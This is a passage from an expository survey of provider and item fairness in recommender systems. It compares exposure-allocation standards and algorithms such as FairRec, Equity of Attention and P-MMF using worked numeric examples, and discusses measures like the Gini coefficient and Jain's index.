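A fair chance could mean an equal share for every item, which here is one unit each. Li and Hong use the same kind of target for providers and call it equal opportunity. The great advantage of this target is that it needs no estimate of merit, so it cannot pass on errors in the estimates or the effects of past neglect.

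The main objection to equal exposure is that it ignores who sees the item. The service can show A to User 1 and B to User 2, for a utility of 1.2, or do the reverse, for a utility of 0.8. Both count as perfectly fair under equal exposure. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* gives the example of recommending niche films to a general audience, which would make exposure more equal but users less satisfied. The filmmakers might also gain little, since few of those viewers would watch.

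### Exposure in proportion to merit

Many researchers instead require exposure to follow merit, as Wang and Joachims did for groups. For single items, the general form is:

(exposure of item i) / f(merit of item i) = (exposure of item j) / f(merit of item j)

The function f converts an item's merit into the exposure it deserves, and most studies simply set f(x) = x. In the example, A then gets 1.3 units and B gets 0.7. The best way to reach this split is to show User 1 only A, and User 2 A on 30% of visits and B on 70%. The strongest argument for the rule is that items of similar merit get similar exposure, and a much better item gets much more.

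But the choice of f is hard to justify, because nothing about the two items determines which function is right. Saito and Joachims ask why exposure should be proportional to merit rather than, for example, to its square. B's exposure falls to 0.45 with the square and rises to 0.85 with the square root.

They also object that the rule counts exposure to people who have no use for the item. A hiring platform could show men mostly for high-paying jobs and women mostly for low-paying ones, and still give every candidate the exposure their merit warrants.

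In the two-item example, B's 0.7 units all come from User 2 and are worth 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 in relevance. If the service ranked the items at random, B would get half a unit from each user, worth 0.35 in total. So B does worse under the merit rule than under random ranking.

Saito and Joachims proved that this shortfall can grow with the size of the market. In their construction, with 100 users and 100 items, the least relevant item gets at most about 4% of the value it would get from random lists. But that item is only 1% as relevant as the best one, so someone who judges fairness by merit may see nothing wrong with this. The theorem is a strong objection only for people who think each item should get at least the value it would get from random ranking.

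### Minimums and the worst-off

A less demanding standard is an exposure guarantee:

exposure of each item ≥ m

The service chooses the minimum exposure m, which cannot exceed the average exposure per item. This minimum keeps items from being invisible and lets relevance determine how the rest of the exposure is divided. It also gives a new item a chance to collect some clicks, without which the system can hardly estimate the item's merit. If m is 0.5 in the example, A gets 1.5 units and B gets 0.5.

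In a guarantee of at least m appearances per item, the choice of m is arbitrary, and the remaining exposure can be as unequal as before. System C, in which the most popular items each appeared in 991 lists and the rest in one, satisfies a guarantee of one appearance. The number of places also limits what a service can guarantee. With 50,000 items and 10,000 places per round, guaranteeing each item one appearance every five rounds would use every place. Guaranteeing one every 50 rounds would use a tenth of them.

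One choice for m is the maximin share, which Patro and colleagues used in a 2020 method called FairRec, as Saito and Joachims note. An item's maximin share is the smallest bundle left after dividing all the places as evenly as possible into as many bundles as there are items. If places are indivisible and all worth the same, dividing 10,000 places among 50,000 bundles leaves 40,000 empty, so the guarantee in a single round is zero.

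Max-min fairness has no fixed minimum. It makes the worst-off item as well off as possible, then the next worst-off, and so on:

maximize (the smallest benefit that any item receives)

This prevents a service from taking exposure from the items that have the least and giving it to items that already have plenty. The playlist study gives some support for prioritizing the least-exposed items, since songs that had been on the fewest playlists had the largest relative gains from a new listing.

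The result of max-min fairness depends on what counts as a benefit. If the benefit is exposure, and the service can put any item in any place, max-min fairness is the same as equal exposure. If the benefit is exposure weighted by relevance, less relevant items must get more exposure to compensate. In the example, B gets 1.36 units and A only 0.64, although both users prefer A. With one user and two items of relevance 1 and 0.01, the almost irrelevant item would get 99% of the exposure.

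### Envy and random ranking

Saito and Joachims avoid choosing f by borrowing two conditions from the economics of fair division, which studies how to share out goods among people who value them differently. They start from impact, meaning what an item gains from its places. In their main version it is:

impact = sum over users of (exposure to the user) × (relevance to the user)

The first condition is envy-freeness. An item "envies" another if the other's places would give it more impact than its own do, and a fair ranking leaves no item in that position:

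(impact of item i in its own places) ≥ (impact of item i in item j's places), for every i and j

The second condition is that no item does worse than under uniform random ranking, in which every order is equally likely. A platform can rank items randomly without any data or training, so Saito and Joachims regard a worse result as active harm and a reason for the provider to leave.

The merit rule breaks both conditions in the example. B's impact is 0.28, less than the 0.35 it would get from random ranking. It is also less than the 0.42 B would get in A's places, since A has all of User 1's exposure.

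The table compares the standards. Where a standard allows several divisions, the table uses the one with the highest utility.

| Standard | Exposure of A | Exposure of B | Impact on A | Impact on B | User utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (relevance only) | 2.00 | 0 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Minimum of 0.5 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 1.05 | 0.20 | 1.25 |
| Proportional to merit | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.28 | 1.23 |
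| No envy, no worse than random | 1.13 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 1.21 |
| Equal exposure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| Max-min on impact | 0.64 | 1.36 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 1.02 |
| Random ranking, for comparison | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

B's fair exposure ranges from 0.5 to 1.36 units depending on the fairness principle, even with the same relevance scores. In *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, Li and colleagues warn that whether a recommender is judged fair may depend as much on the principle chosen as on the recommender itself.

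Part of the disagreement is about what an item gains from its positions in the rankings. Saito and Joachims proved that if an item's benefit depends only on how much exposure it gets, regardless of which users see it, envy-freeness is the same as equal exposure, because item A must have at least as much exposure as item B, and B at least as much as A. The two standards differ only when relevance to the user also counts.

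Their standard works best where different items suit different users, because the service can then show each item to the people who want it. They tested it on simulated data with 100 users and 50 items. When the bias toward popular items was strongest, 80% of the items had substantially less impact under relevance ranking than under random ranking, as did 40% under the merit rule. Their own method left no items substantially worse off than random ranking, but it reduced user utility.

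This definition needs a relevance estimate for every pair of user and item, though, and those estimates may be biased. Doing better than random ranking is also easy for an item in a large catalog. In the 50,000-item service, random ranking shows each item about once every five rounds, usually to someone with no interest in it. Envy-freeness therefore has to provide most of the protection there.

The two conditions usually permit a range of divisions, so a platform still has to choose one. Saito and Joachims choose the one that maximizes the product of the items' impacts, which in the example gives A and B one unit each. They also offer a version that favors high-merit items by an adjustable amount, α. B's impact is 0.36 when α is 1, just above what it gets from random ranking, and 0.24 when α is 2. A platform that uses this version has to decide how strongly merit should count, which is the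 decision Saito and Joachims objected to in the merit rule.

### When merit is uncertain

All these calculations treat the relevance scores as exact. Singh and colleagues argue that the scores never are, and that this is a reason to randomize. Suppose two products have ten reviews each, with averages of 3.9 and 3.8 stars. A service that sorts by average always puts the 3.9 product first, so that product gets more exposure because of a difference that could easily be due to chance.

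"Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty" proposes that if one item is at least as good as another with probability ρ, a fair system should treat it at least as well with probability at least ρ. Suppose two products average 3.9 and 3.8 stars from 10 reviews each. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star and the service knows nothing else, the 3.9 product has only about a 59% chance of being better. It should therefore come first about 59% of the time, and the other product 41%. With 1,000 reviews each and the same averages, that chance would be about 99%, so the 3.9 product should almost always come first.

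For longer lists, the condition applies at every depth k:

(probability that the item is in the top k places) ≥ φ × (probability that it is truly one of the k best)

The platform sets φ between 0 (no fairness requirement) and 1 (full fairness). A simple way to reach full fairness is to draw a plausible merit for each item at random and sort the items by those draws. This rule uses only the order of merit, so it needs no function f to convert merit into exposure.

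Singh and colleagues offer the principle as an axiom and acknowledge that they cannot prove it. They use a job site to illustrate its attractive effect on incentives. The site can identify one strong candidate from a majority group. One of the n people in a minority group is slightly stronger, but the site cannot tell which one. If it maximizes expected merit, it always recommends the majority candidate and has little reason to learn more. Under full fairness it has to recommend each minority candidate with probability 1/n, so it will usually be wrong until it learns to recognize the right one. The harm from the site's ignorance then falls on the site instead of the candidates, though on a recommender the users would share it.

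However, the rule gives lower-scoring items a chance only when the scores are uncertain. If the scores for A and B were certain, A would be the better item for both users, and full fairness would give B nothing. System A would also be fair if its ten items were known to be the best for everyone. An item with a 1% chance of being a masterpiece would get first place no more than 1% of the time, however good it might turn out to be. Singh and colleagues reply that a platform that wants to promote such items should include that aim in its definition of merit. They also accept that biased probability estimates would make the ranking unfair, but think it is better to state such assumptions openly so that others can challenge them.

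The researchers tested the idea at KDD 2020, a data mining conference held online, with a system that recommended papers to participants. It ranked papers by estimated relevance for 213 users and by randomly drawn relevance for 248. Randomization roughly halved the number of papers in the lowest tier of exposure and reduced the Gini coefficient from 0.33 to 0.30, with no statistically significant change in how users engaged with the system. The researchers had to assume how uncertain the relevance estimates were, and they chose an assumption that gave every paper a reasonable chance of being highly relevant to someone. A different assumption would have spread exposure more or less widely.

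### Items or providers

Each of these standards can apply to items or to providers, and the choice can matter as much as the standard. *TFROM* (2021) defines uniform fairness between providers as exposure in proportion to the number of items they offer:

(exposure of provider p) / (number of p's items) = (exposure of provider q) / (number of q's items)

A fair chance could mean equal exposure for every item, but this gives the most total exposure to whoever uploads the most. Suppose a company uploads 900 tracks, 100 singers upload one each, and a service has 10,000 recommendation places to fill. Every track gets 10 places, so the company gets 9,000. If the company uploads another 900 tracks, its total rises to about 9,474 and each singer's falls from 10 to about 5.3, though the singers have done nothing different.

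Equal exposure per provider removes that incentive but penalizes large catalogs. Each of the 101 providers gets about 99 places. A singer's only track gets all 99, while each of the company's 900 tracks gets 0.11 on average, even if some are just as good. The company could get around the rule by opening 900 accounts with one track each, which would restore the original division. *TFROM* also has a quality-weighted version, in which a provider's exposure is proportional to the total quality score of its items. An extra track with a low score then adds little to its provider's exposure, but the rule again depends on the estimates of quality.

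Helping neglected items does not necessarily help neglected providers. *A Graph-based Approach for Mitigating Multi-sided Exposure Bias in Recommender Systems* (Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a three-item list. A re-ranking method replaces some frequently recommended items with rarely seen ones, but all three items still come from the same supplier.

A later extension of the *FairMatch* algorithm has two versions, one that promotes rarely shown items and one that promotes items from rarely shown suppliers. Both were tested on listening data from Last.fm, with albums as items and artists as suppliers. With one base recommender, re-ranking with either version raised album coverage from 46% to about 63%. But the item version raised artist coverage from 59% to 75%, while the supplier version raised it to 90%. A platform that measured only album coverage would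 have judged the two versions equally good.

Many of those additional artists appeared fewer than five times. Counting only artists with at least five appearances, both versions covered 26.6%, barely more than the original 25.7%. The supplier version had a clearer advantage with a neural base recommender, raising coverage on this measure from 40% to 48.5%, while the item version reached 42%. The choice between items and suppliers makes no difference to an artist with only one album, and most suppliers in the data had only one item.

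In *Examining the Impact of Multi-Objective Recommender Systems on Providers Bias*, Shafiloo and Stefanidis (2024) found a similar gap on MovieLens, with directors as the providers. They compared two standard recommenders with three re-ranking methods designed to include less popular films. Film coverage rose from 53–54% to 64–69%, but director coverage rose only from 51–52% to 57–61%. Some of the newly recommended films presumably came from directors who already had other films in the lists. Shafiloo and Stefanidis suggest adding a separate objective for providers, since none of the three methods had one.

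### Which items count at all

The volume of AI-generated music has made the choice between fairness to items and fairness to providers more pressing. The streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all new tracks on peak days, according to its announcement *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026). If every item got equal exposure, AI-generated music would get about half the exposure for new tracks on those days. A guarantee of 100 appearances per track would commit Deezer to nearly nine million appearances for each day's AI-generated tracks, and anyone with a music generator could raise that number by uploading more.

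Deezer responded by labeling these tracks and excluding them from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. It removed more than 42 million this way between January 2025 and August 2026. Deezer says that fully AI-generated music accounts for only 1–3% of streams, and that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. It says it wants to keep the tracks from diluting the royalty pool. Deezer sells its detection technology to other companies, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the problem as serious.

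None of the standards for dividing exposure would justify this exclusion by itself. In a survey that Deezer commissioned, 97% of people could not tell AI-generated songs from a human-made one in a blind test. This suggests that a merit rule based on listeners' reactions might give some AI-generated tracks a substantial share, though it does not prove that people would like both equally. Deezer instead decided beforehand which tracks have a claim to recommendations, based on how they were made and the fraud associated with AI-generated tracks. That decision also excludes people who upload AI-generated music honestly. Their tracks can still appear in search results, but Deezer plans to let listeners hide them there before the end of 2026.

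## Algorithms that track exposure across users

A deterministic rule that uses only the current user's scores must give identical lists to users with identical scores. This is why FAR left label D out of the thousandth list as well as the first. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018) point out in *Equity of Attention* that unfairness accumulates when a service repeatedly applies fairness methods designed for a single ranking. To guarantee an individual item its share, a service must record past exposure, plan many users' lists together, or draw lists at random with probabilities that give the right totals on average.

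### Budgets and bids

Burke's auction tracks exposure through each provider's remaining budget. Protected providers as a group get half of the total budget B and the others get the rest, so each of p protected providers starts with B/(2p) and each of q others with B/(2q). With 10 protected providers, 90 others and a total budget of 1,800, each protected provider starts with 90 units and each of the others with 10. To treat all 100 alike, the platform would have to give each of them 18.

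When a user asks for recommendations, providers with suitable items bid to have them included. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Burke suggests that each provider's bid should be proportional to:

(remaining budget) × (quality of the item) / (number of opportunities still to come)

Suppose 100 visits remain, with one place each. A protected provider with 90 units and an item of quality 0.5 bids 90 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.45. Another provider with 10 units and an item of quality 0.9 bids 0.09. The protected provider wins and pays 0.09. If these are the only two bidders and the qualities never change, the protected provider wins all 100 visits despite having the worse item, and still has about 43 units left.

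A different multiplier in the bidding rule would use up the budget faster and change this result. Burke compared the rule to an online advertising algorithm that makes budgets run down evenly, but did not test it. Whatever the multiplier, a budget does not guarantee a minimum number of wins.

### Making up for past neglect

Biega and colleagues keep two running totals for each item, the attention it has received and the relevance it has had. They rescale both so that they add up to 1 in each ranking. Fairness requires the two totals to match, so they measure unfairness as:

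unfairness = sum over items of |attention so far − relevance so far|

"Equity of Attention: Amortizing Individual Fairness in Rankings" describes a method that tracks the attention and relevance each item has accumulated across rankings. For each new ranking, the method chooses the order that minimizes the sum of the gaps between the two over all items, while keeping ranking quality at or above a set fraction θ of what ranking by relevance alone would give. The paper calls this amortization because the service makes up for an item's neglect in one ranking with a better place in a later one.

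Suppose items A and B have relevance 0.51 and 0.49, and users see only the top item. On the first visit, unfairness would be 0.98 with A on top and 1.02 with B on top, so A goes on top. On the second visit, A would raise unfairness to 1.96 and B would reduce it to 0.04, so B goes on top. The two keep alternating, except that A gets an extra turn about halfway through. After 100 visits, A has been on top 51 times and B 49 times. Ranking by relevance alone would have put A on top all 100 times, for an unfairness of 98.

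The quality floor can prevent this rotation. A list with B on top has 95% of the quality of a list with A on top, by the measure Biega and colleagues use. A floor of 90% allows the rotation, but a floor of 96% keeps B out permanently. If the relevance scores were 0.6 and 0.4, B's list would have 62% of the quality, and a floor of 80% would keep B from ever appearing, though it is due 40 of every 100 visits. The floor applies to each ranking separately. Biega and colleagues mention limiting the average loss of quality instead, which would let the service show B occasionally.

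Finding the best order is an integer program, an optimization problem that here has one yes-or-no variable for each pairing of an item and a position. A million items would need a trillion variables, so Biega and colleagues re-rank only 100 candidates at a time. The candidates are the few most relevant items, which ensure that the ranking can meet the quality floor, and the items with the largest shortfall in attention.

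They tested the method on Airbnb listings in Boston, Geneva and Hong Kong, using guests' review scores as relevance. Over 20,000 repetitions of one ranking, unfairness grew linearly when listings were ranked by relevance. Without a quality floor, their method kept unfairness low and returned it almost to zero each time every listing had had a turn. This was easier because the review scores were close together. On artificial data where relevance fell exponentially down the list and only the top place counted, any quality floor of 50% or more blocked all changes.

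The shortlist of 100 also caused unfairness to grow steadily in some runs with a floor, because none of the most neglected listings on it was relevant enough to take the top place. The method then went back to ranking by relevance until listings with higher relevance had fallen far enough behind to join the shortlist.

### Drawing lists at random

Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use probabilities instead of a running total. They start with a table that has a row for each item and a column for each place, and each cell holds the probability that the item gets that place. Every row and every column must add up to 1, which makes the table a doubly stochastic matrix. An item's expected exposure is then:

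expected exposure = sum over places of (probability of the place) × (weight of the place)

Both expected exposure and expected utility are simple weighted sums of the probabilities. A standard method called linear programming can therefore find the table with the highest utility that satisfies a given fairness rule. For items A and B, with the usual weights of 1 and 0.63 and exposure in proportion to relevance, the answer is:

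| | First place | Second place |
|---|---|---|
| Item A (relevance 0.51) | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Item B (relevance 0.49) | 0.46 | 0.54 |

The service shows the order A, B to a random 54% of users and the order B, A to the other 46%. If the first position has an exposure of 1 and the second has 0.63, A's expected exposure is 0.54 + 0.46 × 0.63 = 0.83, and B's is 0.80.

With more items, the service can't fill each place in the list with a separate draw from the table, because the same item could come up twice. Instead, it draws a complete ranking. By a theorem of Birkhoff and von Neumann, any doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted mix of complete rankings. If three items each have a one-in-three chance of each place, for example, the mix could be ABC, BCA and CAB, each with probability 1/3.

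Singh and Joachims mostly apply the method to groups. In one example, three male job applicants have relevance 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three female applicants have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Ranked by relevance, the women get 45% less exposure under the usual position weights (the paper gives 30%), although their average relevance is only 0.03 lower. In a nearly identical example, Singh and Joachims made each group's exposure proportional to its relevance, but exposure still fell just as steeply from one man to the next. They note that treating each applicant as a group of one would turn the same rule into individual fairness.

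Some exposure targets are impossible to meet. In a list of two, A can get at most 1/1.63, or 61%, of the exposure, even if it always comes first, so no set of probabilities would satisfy the rule if A were due 70%. Singh and Joachims suggest adding more items to the ranking, which widens the range of possible shares.

The guarantee also holds only on average. If each of 100 items has a 10% chance of appearing in each of 1,000 users' lists, the expected number of appearances per item is 100, but the actual number will typically be off by about 9. If the service makes a new draw at each visit, these errors mostly cancel out, and after 100 visits per user the typical error is below 1%. However, Singh and Joachims recommend always showing the same user the same ranking for the same query, because this makes the service easier to use. The typical error then stays at about 9%, because every later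 visit repeats the result of the first draw.

A service that runs a separate draw for each user needs no information about other users, but it can't direct items to the people who want them most. In the earlier example with two users and one visible place, User 1 rated items A and B at 0.8 and 0.3, and User 2 rated them at 0.5 and 0.4. If each user's exposure is split in proportion to that user's ratings, A gets 1.28 units and B gets 0.72, with a total utility of 1.12. Planning for both users together gives almost the same exposure, 1.30 and 0.70, but raises utility to 1.23 because B appears only to User 2.

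Later papers made the random draw more practical. A table for 100 items can require a mix of up to 9,802 rankings. *Introducing the Expohedron for Efficient Pareto-optimal Fairness-Utility Amortizations in Repeated Rankings* (2022) gives each item its own exposure target and works with the expohedron, the set of all combinations of exposure that a mix of rankings can produce. According to *Towards Efficient Pareto-optimal Utility-Fairness between Groups in Repeated Rankings* (2024), this reduces the maximum from 9,802 rankings to 100, one per item. Computing time then grows a little faster than the square of the number of items, instead of roughly the fifth power.

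*Fairness of Exposure in Light of Incomplete Exposure Estimation* (2022) extends the theorem to short lists, which have no room for most items. The method adds invisible places until there are as many places as items, splits the larger table into rankings, and keeps only the visible part of each ranking.

### A guaranteed number of showings

Patro, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *FairRec*, wanted a firm minimum for providers, which they compare to a minimum wage. They treat each item as a separate producer and count every place in a list equally. By default, the minimum is the maximin share, which depends on the numbers of users (m), places per list (k) and items (n):

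maximin share = m × k / n, rounded down

With 1,000 users, lists of ten and 100 items, that is 100 showings each. FairRec makes this many copies of every item and distributes them in two phases:

1. In the round-robin phase, users take turns in a fixed order. Each gets the most relevant item that still has copies left and is not already in their list. The rounds continue until the copies run out or the next user can't take any of those that remain.
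2. In the filling phase, any places still empty go to the most relevant items, with no limit on copies.

In this example, 100 copies of each of the 100 items fill all 10,000 places. If the first phase distributes them all, every item gets exactly 100 showings, and relevance decides only which users see which items. A platform can set a lower minimum, such as 50 copies of each item. The first phase would then use up to 5,000 places and leave the rest to be filled by relevance.

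The first phase can also get stuck. Suppose three users each need two of three items, so each item's maximin share is two showings. User 1 prefers A, then B; user 2 prefers B, then A; and user 3 prefers C, then A.

| | User 1 | User 2 | User 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | A | B | C |
| Second round | B | A | None (only C is left) |
| Filling phase | | | A |

User 3 already has C, so C's second copy goes unused. A is shown three times, B twice and C once. If User 2 had taken C instead of A in the second round, each item could have been shown twice.

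Patro and colleagues therefore proved a slightly weaker guarantee. At least n − k items get the full maximin share, and the rest get at least one showing. In the 100-item example, at least 90 items are guaranteed 100 showings each, but up to ten could in principle get far fewer.

Users also have a guarantee, called envy-freeness up to one item. A user may prefer someone else's list to their own, but not once the best item is removed from that other list. This holds because users take turns picking items. Your first pick is at least as good for you as anyone else's second pick, because you chose before they made it. Your second is at least as good as their third, and so on, so only their first pick can make you prefer their list.

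The minimum depends heavily on the catalog. Patro and colleagues tested FairRec on data from Google's local business listings, with 11,172 users and 855 businesses. For lists of 20, the maximin share is 261 showings per business. On Last.fm, with 1,892 users and 17,632 artists, it is two, and it would be zero for lists shorter than ten.

With a standard recommender and lists of 20, the less exposed half of the providers had only 5% of the exposure on Google and 11% on Last.fm. FairRec's minimums made exposure much more even, though providers lost up to 20% of their previous exposure on average.

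*Towards Fair Recommendation in Two-Sided Platforms* (2022) introduced FairRecPlus, a variant that swaps items between users' lists to improve them while keeping both guarantees. Neither version considers whether several items belong to the same provider. When *TFROM* added up exposure by provider, it found that FairRec's results were less even.

### Raising the lowest provider

FairRec's minimum is the same however much relevance it costs. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *P-MMF*, let the two compete. Their method tries to maximize:

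(average relevance of users' lists) + λ × (smallest value of e/γ for any provider)

Here e is the number of places a provider has received and γ is the maximum it is allowed. The second term applies max-min fairness to providers' exposure, and λ sets the term's weight.

Solving this exactly would require the service to know in advance who will visit, so the method keeps a penalty for each provider and updates it after every visit. When a user arrives, it ranks items by relevance minus their provider's penalty. Suppose a large label's song scores 0.80 for a user and a small label's song scores 0.75. If the large label's penalty is 0.10 and the small label's is zero, the small label's song ranks higher, with 0.75 against 0.70. The method also leaves out any provider that has reached its maximum.

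Xu and colleagues proved an upper limit on the method's regret, which is how far its result is expected to fall short of the best possible with full knowledge of the visitors. Storing one value per provider also reduces the computation needed for large catalogs. In their tests on four public datasets, the method did better than earlier ones.

But low regret doesn't guarantee any provider a minimum exposure, because the best possible result may leave some providers with none. In System A, 90 providers were unseen. The second term depends on the lowest exposure, so it doesn't improve until all 90 have been shown. If each replacement lowers relevance by 0.1, and γ is 1,000 for every provider, showing all 90 is worthwhile only if λ is more than 9. With a smaller λ, the method could leave all 90 unseen and still be optimal by its own objective.

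### Protecting groups and their members together

A service may need to reserve places for a group and also share them fairly among the group's members. García-Soriano and Bonchi (2021), in *Maxmin-Fair Ranking*, do this by drawing at random from the rankings that satisfy the group rule. They choose the probabilities to maximize the expected benefit to the worst-off individuals. Their exact algorithm runs in polynomial time.

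In the extended System A, two of the ten places in every list go to a protected group of 20 providers, but eighteen of them are never shown. Drawing two members at random for each user would solve this problem. Each member would have a 2 in 20, or 10%, chance of appearing in a given list, and would appear about 100 times over 1,000 lists. With only two places per list, no method can give the worst-off member a higher chance. Members would get this equal share only on average, although every list would still include two of them.

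A newer method builds both aims into the scores. In a 2026 paper, Li, Cheng and colleagues leave the original recommender unchanged and train a small neural network to add a correction to each score. The training penalizes two kinds of imbalance:

(weight 1) × (gap between the groups' shares and their targets) + (weight 2) × (gap between the shares within each group and their targets)

Each gap is a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, which is zero when they match. A third term in the training objective penalizes loss of accuracy. Training can't learn directly from sorting a list because the order changes abruptly, so the method uses a gradual version in which each item has a probability of landing in each position.

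They divided providers by past exposure into the top 20%, the middle 60% and the bottom 20%, and set a target of one-third of the exposure for each group. With 100 providers, each provider in the top or bottom group is due 1.67% of the exposure, and each one in the middle is due 0.56%. As with Burke's budgets, members of different groups get unequal shares because the groups differ in size but have the same total. The platform can avoid this by making each group's target proportional to its size.

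By one measure, the Gini coefficient, providers fared better than under the eight other methods in the study. The coefficient fell from 0.73 to 0.63 for beauty brands and from 0.77 to 0.64 for film and TV brands on Amazon, and from 0.94 to 0.85 for brewers on the site RateBeer. Ranking quality fell by about 6% on the two Amazon datasets and 13% on RateBeer, although the paper describes the loss of accuracy as negligible.

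The same tests show why the second term matters. CPFair, an earlier re-ranking method, moved the most exposure away from the top group of beauty brands, but exposure within the middle and bottom groups became more unequal because a few brands in each received most of the added exposure.

Rio, Soare and Amer-Yahia (2025), in *Producer-Fairness in Sequential Bundle Recommendation*, consider services that recommend several items as a set, such as restaurants within walking distance of each other. A fair list of single items isn't enough to make the sets fair, because choosing items that go together changes which ones appear. Rio et al. give each group of producers a target share, within some tolerance, of all the slots in the sets shown to a series of users.

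The exact method finds the best bundle for each user that keeps every group's exposure so far within tolerance. It met the targets when a solution existed. But on the Amazon data it found no solution when the tolerance was below 20%, and with 200 candidate items it averaged 89 seconds per user on MovieLens and 184 on Yelp.

A faster method starts with the most relevant item and then adds items one by one, each time choosing the highest value of:

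(quality of the bundle with the item) + λ × (target share of the item's group − its share so far)

If a group is due 50% of places and has had 30%, its items get a bonus of 0.2λ. An adaptive version doubles λ after any user if the groups are too far from their targets, and halves it if they are comfortably close. This version took less than a hundredth of a second per user. Across 500 users on Amazon and Yelp, fairness settled just above the required level.

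The groups in these tests were popularity levels or countries, so a single producer could still get no exposure. The exact method would not work if each producer were its own group. With 100 producers, each due 1% of places, all 100 would have to appear in the first user's bundle, which holds only 6 or 12 items. The faster method could still run, because its bonus is only a preference, but Rio and colleagues did not test it this way.

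### When users arrive one at a time

A service can choose the items in a promotional email for all its users together, but most recommendations have to be ready when someone opens the app. The table shows what each method still guarantees in that second case.

| Method | Record kept between users | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| Burke | Remaining budgets | A spending limit for each provider, but no minimum exposure |
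| Biega and colleagues | Attention and relevance of each item | The quality floor in every list, but no limit on unfairness |
| Singh and Joachims | None | Each item's expected exposure, if the rule is feasible |
| Patro and colleagues | None, because all lists are made together | Neither guarantee as proved |
| Xu and colleagues | Prices and remaining places of providers | A limit on expected regret, but no fixed minimum |
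| García-Soriano and Bonchi | None | The group rule in every list and each member's expected share |
| Li, Cheng and colleagues | None after training | No guarantee |
| Rio and colleagues (exact method) | Each group's places so far | The group targets, as long as a solution exists |

Li, Cheng and colleagues' network learns from exposure across many users, but once it is in use, its corrections depend only on the current user and the item. This makes the network fast, but if different kinds of users start visiting, exposure can drift from the target and the corrections will not adjust.

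Patro and colleagues suggest that FairRec could handle online use by planning only for the users who are active at the time, but they leave a fully online version to future work. The minimum exposure for providers is easier to guarantee online than the limit on envy between users. Suppose a service expects 1,000 visits, has promised each of 100 items 50 showings, and starts by giving each user the same ten popular items. The other 90 items need 4,500 places, so the service could wait until the last 450 users and fill their lists with those items. Every provider would get its minimum, but those 450 users would envy the first 550 by far more than one item.

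Waiting is also risky for providers. If only 900 people visit, the neglected items get 3,500 places (about 39 showings each) instead of 4,500. Reserving four or five places in every list from the start would be fairer to users and would still give each neglected item about 45 showings from 900 visitors.

The online version of *TFROM* limits each provider's exposure instead of guaranteeing a minimum. After each request, it recalculates how much exposure every provider should have had by then. It fills the next list with the most relevant items whose providers would stay within that amount, then fills any places left over with the most relevant remaining items. With 100 equal providers and lists of ten, a provider's fair amount is only 0.045 units per request. The last place in a list is worth 0.29, so no item fits within the limit until the seventh request, and the first six users get their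 usual lists. The method therefore needs no special starting procedure, but the most popular providers get more exposure early on.

Making up for missed exposure later works only if the item is still available and relevant. Xu and colleagues think that long-term fairness suits long-lived items, such as games and clothes. Biega and colleagues found that their method took longer on data from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where each author appeared in relatively few rankings. A job advert may appear in even fewer before it expires, and extra exposure after that does not help the employer.

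## Measuring how evenly exposure falls

To detect the failures described so far, an auditor needs every list the service produced over some period. The auditor also needs the full catalog, with each item's provider, because items that were never shown don't appear in the lists. The result depends on the length of the period. If a service works through 50,000 items with 10,000 places per round, exposure looks very unequal after one round and perfectly equal after five.

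With these records, counting each item's exposure is easy. Summarizing thousands of counts is harder, because every common measure leaves something out.

### Entropy, Jain's index and group gaps

Besides the Gini coefficient, researchers often use Jain's index, which comes from work on sharing capacity in computer networks:

Jain's index = (sum of exposures)² / (n × sum of squared exposures)

It is 1 when all n items have the same exposure. If only some items appear and they share the exposure equally, the index is the fraction that appear, so System A gets 0.10. Entropy uses each item's share p of the total exposure:

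entropy = −(sum over items of p × log p)

With logarithms to base n, entropy is also 1 when exposure is equal. Another measure, from the FairRec paper, is the fraction of items that get at least the maximin share, which is 100 showings in the 100-item example. In the table, higher values mean fairer exposure for every measure except the Gini coefficient.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
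| Coverage | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |
| Items with at least 100 showings | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Jain's index | 0.10 | 1 | 0.102 |
| Entropy | 0.50 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.90 | 0 | 0.891 |

Only coverage gives System C a perfect score. Jain's index squares the exposures, so it depends mainly on the most-shown items and hardly changes when 90 items go from zero showings to one. Entropy changes a little more, but its middling score of 0.50 for System A is misleading, because exposure there is as unequal as lists of ten allow.

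None of these measures depends on whose items appear. If one company owned all ten items in System A, every item-level figure in the table would stay the same. Comparing group averages, on the other hand, can hide uneven exposure within a group. In the extended System A, the gap between group averages is zero even though 18 of the 20 protected providers are unseen.

### Scores that cannot reach their limits

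In *Evaluation Measures of Individual Item Fairness for Recommender Systems*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2023) examined eight measures of how evenly exposure is spread across individual items and found problems with all of them. The most common problem is that no realistic set of lists can reach either end of a measure's nominal range of 0 to 1.

In the 50,000-item service, exposure in one round is most even when the lists show 10,000 different items once each. The Gini coefficient is still 0.80, because the other 40,000 items get no exposure. A manager who saw that figure might well order changes to a system that is already as equal as possible. The coefficient reaches 1 only if a single item fills every place in every list.

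Rampisela and colleagues correct for this by rescaling:

corrected score = (score − worst possible) / (best possible − worst possible)

In the worst case, everyone gets the same k items, as in System A. The best case spreads the places as evenly as whole numbers allow. For the Gini coefficient, where 0 is best, "worst" and "best" swap places in the formula. A raw coefficient of 0.85 in the 50,000-item service then becomes 0.25, which is a much better indication of how evenly the system spreads exposure.

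The correction fixes the ends of each scale, but it doesn't make different scales comparable. System C's corrected score is 0.002 by Jain's index, 0.03 by entropy and 1 by coverage. The correction is also incomplete for a Gini coefficient with position weights, because nobody has a formula for the most even arrangement when there are more places than items.

### Scores that miss the failure

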